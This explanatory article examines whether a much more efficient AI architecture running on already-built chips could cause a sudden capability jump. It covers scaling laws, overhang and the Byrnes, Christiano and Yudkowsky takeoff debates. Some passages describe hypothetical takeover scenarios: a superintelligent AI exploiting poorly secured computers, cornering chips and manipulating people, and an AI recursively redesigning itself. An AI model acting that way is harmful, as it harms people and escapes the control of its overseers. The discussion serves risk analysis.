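# Sudden capability jumps from a more efficient AI architecture on existing compute

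## Architectures, compute and what a jump would mean

A sudden capability jump from a more efficient architecture is a hypothetical event in which researchers find a much better design for neural networks and a company immediately runs it on chips it had already bought for the old design. If the new design needed a thousandth of the computation to reach a given skill, the company could use it at full scale without waiting for new factories or data centers. Some researchers fear that AI could go from unimpressive to dangerous this way within months, with little warning. Others expect new designs to start weak and need years of engineering before they overtake the old ones.

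### Architecture, training and running a model

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and large language models have billions of them, some more than a trillion. The *architecture* specifies what the network's parts compute and how they connect. People choose the architecture, and training then sets the parameters.

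Almost all leading language models use the *transformer*, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then processes each list separately. After many layers, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Attention compares tokens pair by pair, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Many rival architectures are designed to avoid this growth.

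In training, the network predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This happens over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the parameters.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. For a standard transformer with N parameters and D tokens of training text, training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, and running the model takes roughly 2 × N FLOP per token. The compute used to train a model would therefore be enough to run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

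### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gains

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size and data. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, plot error against compute and fit a curve, usually of this form:

L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−b)

Here L is the error in predicting text, C is training compute, and L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and the *scaling exponent* b sets how fast error falls as compute grows. If b is 0.05, ten times more compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and a thousand times more removes about 29%. In an early 2025 analysis, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the inputs to AI, linked such curves to the growth of training runs, reasoning that a lab can expect a better model from a larger run because error falls predictably with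 compute.

The same curve can be used to measure how much compute a better method saves. If the old architecture needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain error and a new one needs 10^23, the new architecture's *compute-equivalent gain* is ten. Because b is small, a modest drop in error can correspond to a very large gain. In the example above, a method that removed 29% of the reducible error at equal compute would have a compute-equivalent gain of a thousand. Each figure applies to a particular scale, and a gain measured on small models may grow or vanish on large ones.

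Such efficiency gains accumulate all the time. Epoch AI estimated that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, has on average needed only about a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of performance. It considered this estimate very uncertain and expected the rate to be faster if improvements to the later stages of training were included.

### The idea of a hardware overhang

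In an early account, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that computing power kept getting cheaper while nobody could yet write the software for general intelligence. Once somebody did, copies of the AI could spread across the large amount of cheap hardware that already existed until they outnumbered people. Muehlhauser and Salamon called this situation a "computing overhang".

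LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on a forum about AI and rationality, cites their paper and puts more weight on efficiency. It defines an overhang as a situation where new algorithms use existing computing power far better than earlier ones. In October 2012, its editors pointed to chess programs that searched deeper and to IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, which ran many operations in parallel over large databases. Both could use more hardware, but the editors doubted that scaling up such techniques was the best use of it.

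The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He modelled the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI of modest effect to AI far beyond human ability, as the effort and skill that go into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. An overhang lowers that resistance because the owners of a newly capable program can expand it without building more hardware. Bostrom added that if one missing insight had long held back human-level AI, the program that finally included that insight might go directly from below human level to far above it.

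*Hardware overhang* here means that enough chips already exist to run a new method far beyond the scale at which it was first shown to work. In 2012 and 2014, this was mostly a conjecture about future hardware. Since then, the transformer's success has drawn investment in a very large stock of specialized chips.

### The accelerator fleet and the largest training runs

AI accelerators are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. These chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in equivalents of one chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10^15 per second. The peak rates are specifications, and real performance can differ.

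Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Delivery and installation take time, so only about 16 million were running if chips took one quarter to come online, or 12 million if they took two. The stock had tripled within the year.

The fleet has grown since. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, cumulative deliveries passed 40 million H100-equivalents around the end of September and will pass 50 million around the end of the year. The total in operation lags deliveries by about three months. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that some 60 very large sites hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI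 compute, which implies a similar total of about 44 million. That count is dated July 2026 but includes sites still under construction, so it is probably too high for that date.

Ownership of compute is concentrated, with about 72% of what has been installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute that five developers of leading models controlled at the end of 2025, from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. These estimates total about 6 million, well under half of the chips then running.

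The largest known training run, by Epoch AI's count, produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. If that trend continued from Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. No developer has published a figure that would confirm this, and data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025.

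The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At a third of peak speed, that many chips would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days. A research group using a thousand H100s for a week would get about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the group showed in that week that a new architecture worked, one existing site could run it at about 15,000 times the scale.

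### How many years of progress a jump would equal

One way to measure a jump is by how long the existing trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply, so if frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A sudden gain of G is then equivalent to log(G) / log(12) years of progress, or 2.8 years for a thousandfold gain. With the current estimate of fivefold growth in compute, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the same gain is equivalent to about 2.6 years.

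The result depends on the expected trend. Epoch AI argued that the leading labs may be using much of the world's AI compute within a few years, and that their compute could not then keep growing much faster than chip production. The table includes a case with such a slowdown, in which compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and a case that counts only algorithmic progress.

| Sudden gain | Compute 5×, algorithms 3× a year | Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | Compute 2.5×, algorithms 3× | Algorithms 3× alone |
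|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 100-fold | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.6 years | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.1 years | 5.6 years | 6.9 years | 12.6 years |

The last column best shows how unusual a discovery would be, because it compares one algorithmic gain with the normal rate of algorithmic gains. The columns that include compute better show how far AI systems would leap ahead of expectation. In those columns, even a thousandfold gain equals only about three years of progress (2.6 to 3.4), because the trend is already so steep. Three years is still a long time in this field, roughly the gap between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the models of early 2026.

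These figures apply only if the developer uses the new method in a training run as large as the biggest of its day. A thousandfold efficiency gain in a run one-thousandth that size would only match the existing frontier. That could still matter, because a thousand H100s can perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimated frontier, in about three months. Epoch AI distinguishes between an "access effect" of better algorithms, which lets more groups reach a given level of capability, and a "performance effect", which lets the best-equipped groups reach a higher one. Fears of a sudden jump mostly concern the performance effect.

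### Three uses for existing hardware

A developer with a better architecture and a large stock of chips could use both in one larger training run. But even all of the roughly 40 million existing H100-equivalents, joined into a single machine, would offer less than 40 times the compute of Colossus 2, and no company could free more than a fraction of them. Most of a thousandfold jump beyond today's frontier would therefore have to come from the algorithm.

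A lab could also use the chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments rather than final training runs. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With an architecture a thousand times more efficient, a thousand H100s could train an equivalent model in under nine hours. Researchers could then test a range of variations in weeks instead of years, if they had ideas worth trying.

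Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind running more copies. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in a hundred days. As a rule, training takes three times as much compute per token as running a model, so the same chips could afterwards generate about 5 million tokens a second, enough for some 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The true number would be lower because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but newer hardware suits this work better than its FLOP/s rating implies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

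An architecture that takes less compute to train may not take less to run. If a new architecture reached the same skill with a thousandth of the data but just as many parameters, training would take a thousandth of the compute, but each copy would take as much to run as before. If the saving came from a smaller model, each copy would also take less compute to run. "A thousand times more efficient" can therefore mean that training takes far less compute, that existing hardware can run far more copies, or both.

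### A new architecture or a new paradigm

People who discuss such a jump can mean different kinds of change. A revision of the transformer is a modest one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made several in its V3 model of December 2024, including a more compact form of attention and a different way of dividing work among specialized sub-networks. Epoch AI noted that V3 matched or exceeded Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and regarded this as part of the usual progress. Little outside the architecture changed, and the model still learned by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, on ordinary Nvidia chips.

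A *paradigm* is an approach to building AI, covering the architecture, the learning method and the source of the training signal. A system that learned continually from its own experience, using a different learning rule from today's networks, would belong to a new paradigm. The transformer was a smaller step because it replaced an earlier kind of language network but kept the same basic training method.

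The yearly threefold gain already includes changes like DeepSeek's, so the table is a fair guide to the next change of that kind. It is a much weaker guide to a new paradigm, because the trend behind it comes almost entirely from work within the present one. A jump from a new paradigm might not even be measurable as a compute-equivalent gain, because the new system could acquire a skill that no transformer could learn at any scale.

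## The case for a sudden jump

The most detailed recent case for a sudden jump concerns a new paradigm rather than another revision of the transformer. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025, with a note added in July 2026), Steven Byrnes argued that large language models will never become AGI and that a different algorithm, resembling the one in the human brain, eventually will. "Foom" is slang for an explosively fast takeoff. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who works mainly from neuroscience.

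He uses "AGI" to mean AI that could, for example, write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His rough guess is that the new paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years and need a thousandth of the training compute used for 2022's language models. Once it does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow after zero to 30 person-years of further research, and within about two years.

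### An algorithm nobody has found yet

Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. People used the same brain design to take up farming, physics and rocketry, none of which they had evolved to do. Economists tend to expect people to have to adapt AI to each industry, while many AI researchers expect AI systems to take over that work. Byrnes expects the work to disappear, because a sufficiently general learner would pick up each new job as a person does.

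Byrnes thinks such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive suddenly when they could have come years earlier, but his exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase and the bat are weak precedents, because few people were looking for either, while companies spend billions of dollars looking for better AI algorithms. Causal inference is a closer match. Byrnes writes that statisticians were confused about it for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

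Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that carries a million-dollar prize and was still open in 2025. He argued that the lack of a proof did not show that the proof must be intricate, since many proofs are hard to find but elegant in hindsight. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude and written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

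The hypothesis is therefore no longer an example of a problem that resists all effort. Whether it still supports Byrnes's other point depends on the length of the proof, and so far the proof is not short. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, put the original at about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version that also passed every check. At about 76,000 lines, it is more than 200 times shorter but still very long for a proof. Alpöge's written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

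Mathematicians are trying to write a version of the proof that people can read. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation in December but did not derive the arithmetic bound on which it depends. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected reactions to the proof. In it, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio noted that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years. A short proof may still emerge, but for now the example counts somewhat against Byrnes, because a proof that needs 50 years of recent theory is not one that people had simply overlooked.

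### A thousandth of GPT-4's compute

Byrnes points out that different architectures already follow different scaling laws. Measurements published in 2020 showed one curve for transformers and another for LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. A very different learning algorithm would have its own curve, so today's curves cannot be used to predict how much compute it would need. This does not show that it would need less. Byrnes bases the thousandfold figure on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he does not defend the figure in the essay.

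A training run that used a thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP. An H100's peak rate in sixteen-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, is about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, ten H100s would deliver 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and finish the run in 5 million seconds, or 58 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $42,000.

| Hardware, at 40% utilization | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) |
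|---|---|---|
| One gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed | 8 years | 8,000 years |
| Ten H100s | 58 days | 160 years |
| 100,000 H100s, with perfect division of the work | 8 minutes | 6 days |

Byrnes's other guesses imply even less compute. He thinks a single gaming card could train a human-level AI from scratch, perhaps in "many months", which would take roughly a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the amount in the table. His guesses differ by a factor of ten or so, so the thousandfold saving is at least that uncertain.

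In practice, nobody could finish the run in eight minutes, because training proceeds in steps and each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Training a transformer of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and, at 4 million tokens per step, 65,000 steps. To finish in eight minutes, the cluster would have to complete each step in under eight milliseconds. In that time, each chip would have to process about 40 tokens and combine its results with those of 99,999 others, which is far beyond present networks. Larger steps would help only up to a point, because averaging over more tokens eventually stops improving each update. A system that learns by acting faces a further limit, because its experiences have to happen in order.

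However, the same 100,000 chips could do 10,000 separate ten-chip runs in parallel and finish them all in two months, so a lab could test thousands of variants of the algorithm without working out how to split a single run across more chips.

### A small group or a large lab

In Byrnes's own scenario, a small group trains the system on a few chips. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could repeat the work once the method is known. He therefore thinks governments would gain little from knowing where the big data centers are.

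In his scenario, the world's existing chips matter after training, for running the AIs. He expects there to be enough already to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. This roughly fits his guess that each AI would need one gaming card. If an H100 does the work of five such cards, the existing 40 million or so H100-equivalents could run about 200 million AIs.

In the other version, a large lab trains a system with the new algorithm on as many chips as it can free up. A hundred thousand H100s running for a hundred days would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 17,000 times what Byrnes thinks is necessary. If the algorithm kept improving with scale, the first full-size run could produce a system far beyond human level.

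This version also works with a much smaller gain in efficiency. Suppose the new method cuts the compute for a frontier-scale training run by only a factor of ten, from 5 × 10^27 FLOP to 5 × 10^26. Ten H100s would still need about 4,000 years, so the small group could not do the run. A million H100s would need about two weeks if they could work together efficiently. But the lab would have to take chips away from products that earn money, and the method would have to work at a scale where nobody had tried it.

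### Why there might be no useful half-way stage

Language models became useful long before they matched experts, and companies improved them in public over several years. Byrnes attributes this to imitation. A model that learns to predict human text quickly absorbs what people know, and even an imperfect imitation of an expert can be worth paying for. He thinks the same method has a ceiling near existing human knowledge.

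People also learn from one another, but he thinks they do it differently from language models. When Alice does not understand something Bob says, she notices her confusion and asks about it, rather than learning to repeat his sentence in similar situations, as a language model would in training. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language, but a language model trained without grammatical text would not.

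A brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in Go and chess. For most of that process it would be worse than existing language models, so it would attract little money or attention. Byrnes expects that developers would have to overcome every serious obstacle to superintelligence before the system could do intellectual work that language models cannot, because that work already requires using language and reasoning well. Once they had done so, he sees nothing that would stop progress at the human level. More training, and perhaps a larger network, would take the system past it.

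The estimate of zero to 30 person-years therefore covers only the last part of the work. Byrnes starts counting when the paradigm is clearly relevant to AGI, meaning that many people believe it will soon lead there, it is in wide use for intellectual work, or it produces visibly impressive results. Everything before that may take decades. As language models improve, a new system must be better still before it impresses anyone, so the starting point moves later and less visible research remains before superintelligence, even if the total amount of research stays the same. The jump seems sudden partly because of where he starts counting. Developers who followed their own system from infant-like to adult-like ability might see much gradual progress that the public missed.

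Byrnes also assumes that developers could not get an early, useful product by mixing human imitation into the new algorithm. He thinks the mixture would do no better than existing language models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the essay with him, expects developers to make the mixture work, which would make the transition more gradual.

### The missing bottleneck

An artificial brain could have more neurons than a human one and run faster. Its owners could copy it, give it a stronger interest in ideas, and merge what the copies had learned. People who expect a slow takeoff, such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, can answer that developers would use these advantages early to make up for an immature algorithm, so few would be left to add when the system reached human level.

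Byrnes replies that if every advantage is easy to use, progress will be fast, so anyone who predicts a slow takeoff has to name an ingredient that is slow to obtain. Without that ingredient, the new paradigm must still do impressive things but fall short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes cannot think of such an ingredient. In his scenario, the chips already exist, training is short, and the learner does not depend on a large stock of human text. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which he thinks would become much easier to use once somebody understood the brain's algorithm in outline. Greenblatt proposes that the slow ingredient is the algorithm's efficiency, which he expects to improve over years.

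Researchers have found one improvement to language models after another, which might seem to support Greenblatt. Byrnes's note of July 2026 answers this by pointing to a later essay. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argued that the transformer made a huge difference, as did a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Apart from those two, Byrnes put the gain from better architectures and training algorithms since 2018 at no more than about tenfold. He attributed much of the remaining progress to better data and to adjustments for particular hardware. The hardware adjustments can help only until the chips are fully used.

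As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, a drop of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggested that this might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from better data.

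Byrnes expects the equivalent tail of later improvements to be even shorter for a brain-like algorithm. Better data would matter little because the system would not get its abilities from training text, and cheap training runs would let researchers find the remaining improvements quickly. His breakdown is a plausible reconstruction, not a measurement, and it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency triples each year. Byrnes thinks that estimate mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. He says he has never trained a language model and calls the historical comparison weak evidence either way. Even if he is wrong and a tenfold improvement remained to be found after the breakthrough, that would delay a group with ten chips much more than a lab with a thousand.

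### Two years or less, mostly out of sight

Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years. By Byrnes's count, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, includes millions of person-years of research between the same two points, more than 30,000 times as much.

At the short end of Byrnes's range, a single training run passes both points, perhaps in the same week. This requires fast training. Learning in a couple of weeks what takes a person 20 years is a speedup of about 500. Byrnes assumes a speedup of at least 100, from faster processing, many copies learning in parallel, and avoiding some of the inefficiencies of human life. He expects engineers to achieve this early, because nobody would wait a year for a run if a few months of programming could make it much shorter.

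The resulting AI would not know everything, but it would learn quickly. Byrnes imagines a million very fast copies of a scaled-up version of the mathematician John von Neumann, who may know nothing about cryptocurrency. After a day of reading and experimenting, which would feel like months or years to them, they would understand it better than any human expert.

He expects little or no deployment during the transition, perhaps not even inside the company. Until shortly before the end, language models would do everything useful better than the new system. The developers would need little money for chips, so they would not have to sell early versions. An engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by turning it into a product, and people would want time to study it. These reasons fit a small research group better than a large AI company, which has investors and a sales department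 and often releases new models within months. Such a company would probably sell something during a transition that took the full two years, but would hardly have time to if it took a few weeks.

Byrnes thinks this sequence is dangerous because a much more capable system would find many opportunities untouched. He borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities such as poorly secured computers, chips to rent before the price goes up, profitable businesses nobody has started, and people who are easy to manipulate. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems would use up or close off many of these before a stronger one appeared. If AI went from "basically useless" to superintelligence within two years, most would still be there, and the first such system could exploit them before any rival. Byrnes thinks a developer with a long lead and excellent secrecy could deliberately slow down, but by months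 at best.

### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and self-improvement

Byrnes uses Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of progress is effort divided by resistance, so a takeoff can be fast either because effort rises or because resistance falls. *AI 2027* assumes that resistance is high and rising but that effort rises faster, because AI systems do more and more of the research. In Byrnes's scenario, effort can stay constant because resistance drops sharply once somebody has the right paradigm.

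Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, long defended a scenario that would look much like Byrnes's to an observer. A small team with little hardware builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or months. In Yudkowsky's version, however, the speed comes from AI improving its own design. He considered human brains very inefficient and human institutions even more so, and inferred that an AI would soon be far better than people at AI research. In a sequence he sketched in 2021, a company has an AI help build smaller systems and then lets it work on its own design with ten times as much chip time. The improved version designs a better successor, and the cycle repeats. Without this loop, progress would continue at the pace of the human researchers.

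Byrnes agrees that self-improvement could happen but thinks it would come too late to matter much. He expects an AI to become excellent at AI research through the same general competence that makes it good at everything else. By then, the disputed step would already be over, and self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short period. So the objection that AI research needs slow experiments, and cannot speed up as Yudkowsky imagined, barely weakens Byrnes's argument. A weaker point in his argument is that it depends on people finding an algorithm so good that only a little work remains.

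Yudkowsky also made an argument that doesn't depend on self-improvement and is closer to Byrnes's. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, yet only humans have built nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once, and that a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact.

### Whether language models will stall

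Byrnes's scenario begins in a world much like the present one, so it assumes that language models fall short of superintelligence. He wrote that they would not reach it with more data, more reinforcement learning or better tools, "not soon, not ever", but declined to argue the point in the essay. He added that whether he was right would probably become clear quite soon.

Results since then are evidence against an early stall. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain research aids in the same category as a search engine, although Alpöge guided Claude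 through the proof over months of repeated work.

Neither result refutes Byrnes. In a freelance project, the client has already decided what is wanted, and an agent that completes 41% of such projects still fails at more than half. Nobody has shown a language model founding a large company and running it without help. Byrnes's claim is about figuring things out over long periods, and he finds it difficult to say which concrete tasks future models will be unable to do, so the claim is hard to test before the models either reach AGI or clearly stop improving. Still, if language models had reached their limits in 2025, they would not have improved about sixteenfold on paid work in 13 months, and his confidence looks less justified than when he wrote.

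Even if the premise fails, a far more efficient algorithm could still exist. Language models would probably be very capable by the time it arrived, and they might have helped to discover it and might help to contain what it produced. Byrnes has said he is not sure he cares who finds the new paradigm, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the comfort that people who share Byrnes's doubts about language models sometimes take in the time a new paradigm would need. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In one common form, if the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is t / (a + t). The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important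 as deep learning, which the essay takes to be sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. This is somewhat sooner than Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years would suggest. However, the rule uses only the dates of past breakthroughs, so it gives no reason to think that the next one would cut the need for compute a thousandfold.

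## The case for gradual arrival

Most people who expect a gradual arrival of AI accept that algorithms much better than today's may exist, but they doubt that anyone will get from nothing to a very good one in a single step. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that people will use it because it would already be very valuable.

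### Slightly worse versions and competition

Christiano's argument depends on investors' incentives as well as engineering. Suppose a developer could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, he reasoned, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that transformed the economy, and would have made enormous profits in those six months. Investors look for such opportunities, so the world should already have changed a great deal by the time the stronger system appears.

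Christiano turned this into a prediction about growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so his "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky expects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

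In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in an online chat. They briefly discussed a new competitor that starts behind the established method but improves faster. Christiano agreed that such a competitor can bring a very large gain if people adopt it only when it is far ahead, but he bet that they would start using it while it was still slightly worse.

The size of the jump would depend on how often labs compared rival designs with the transformer. Suppose a rival's efficiency relative to the transformer grows tenfold a year. If labs compare the two every year, the rival can be at most ten times as efficient when they first find it ahead, but if they go three years without comparing them, it can be up to a thousand times as efficient.

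Yudkowsky pointed out that a single missing trick can keep an AI system from working at all. His example was batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable. Christiano replied that this happens to individual projects all the time but not at the frontier, where researchers have already made the easy improvements. When they resumed the discussion later that month, Christiano added that small ideas seldom have big effects without a lot of further work. He thought a big improvement was likely to take more work the more people had searched the field.

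A reader of Christiano's essay proposed an exception. Replacing an algorithm whose workload grows too fast with the size of the problem can bring a huge gain at once. Christiano asked for examples with significant economic impact and said that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, may be one. It separates a signal into its frequencies, and for 1,024 samples it cuts the work from about a million steps to about ten thousand. It ran on existing computers, and much of digital signal processing came to depend on it. But a hundredfold gain in AI would equal less than two years of progress at recent rates.

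Christiano also had to explain why humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees with a similar brain. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a simple change could improve it enormously. Astral Codex Ten compared this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump, but only because management had overlooked something obvious. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they would make such a change early.

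Yudkowsky replied that the small change was still possible, and that AI researchers could come across something like it. The human example supports him on that, but it is weak evidence about timing, because developers who test for usefulness at every stage are much more likely than evolution to find the change while the rest of the system is still poor.

### The nuclear pile and the Wright brothers

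Yudkowsky granted that a powerful system will always have some predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have much effect. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction had almost been able to do so an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was a working airplane that flew more slowly.

In a nuclear pile, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The multiplication factor k is the average number of splittings that each splitting causes. At k = 0.999, one splitting leads to about 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 in total before the chain dies out. At k = 1.001, the number of splittings per generation doubles about every 693 generations until something stops the growth. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold, so that a system just above it would produce hugely different results from one just below.

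The Chicago pile is a good counterexample to the idea that a slightly worse design always has only a slightly smaller effect, but a weaker one to Christiano's claim about impact, because the first working pile was not powerful. It produced about half a watt on its first day, in December 1942. The first atomic bomb exploded more than two and a half years later, after the United States had built enormous plants to make the material for it. The Wrights' first working airplane was also limited. Their longest flight on its first day in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and they needed almost two more years to stay in the air for half an hour.

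However, much of the nuclear delay was time spent building plants. A developer with a new architecture would already have the chips, so the history of the bomb is less reassuring about a hardware overhang than about technology in general.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* distinguishes a sudden jump in something that was already improving from the start of progress from zero. The first seems to be quite rare. The second must happen once for anything that starts at zero, as it did for powered flight. Language models already do a lot of paid intellectual work, so a new paradigm would add to progress that is already under way. This favors Christiano's view, unless Byrnes is right that figuring things out independently is a separate ability that language models hardly have.

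Yudkowsky had a better reply to Christiano's argument about profits, which assumes that many investors know which path leads to AGI. Yudkowsky thought the industry could invest a trillion dollars in AI while the decisive method was "a weird prototype off to one side". Somebody could then spend a billion dollars on that prototype before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Similarly, the Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what the world spent on transport. If nobody is funding a method, competition cannot ensure that somebody builds weaker versions of it first.

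Christiano accepted that progress can jump in neglected fields. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, partly to a large lab entering a field of individual programmers. When he and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo again in a follow-up with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of its jump.

Alternatives to language models get more attention now than the scenario of a sudden jump would suggest. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes researchers who think that language models lack something basic to human intelligence and are investing accordingly. This investment makes it more likely that somebody will notice a weak early version of a more efficient architecture, but it could also pay for the chips to scale that version up quickly.

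### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

In 2025 comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt applied the gradual argument to a new paradigm. He expects it to appear first in a weaker form, because nobody will find the most efficient version of the brain's algorithm at the first attempt. He noted that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get from that core to today's models. He thinks the brain is probably much more complex, so even with a "simple(ish) core", the remaining work would take a long time.

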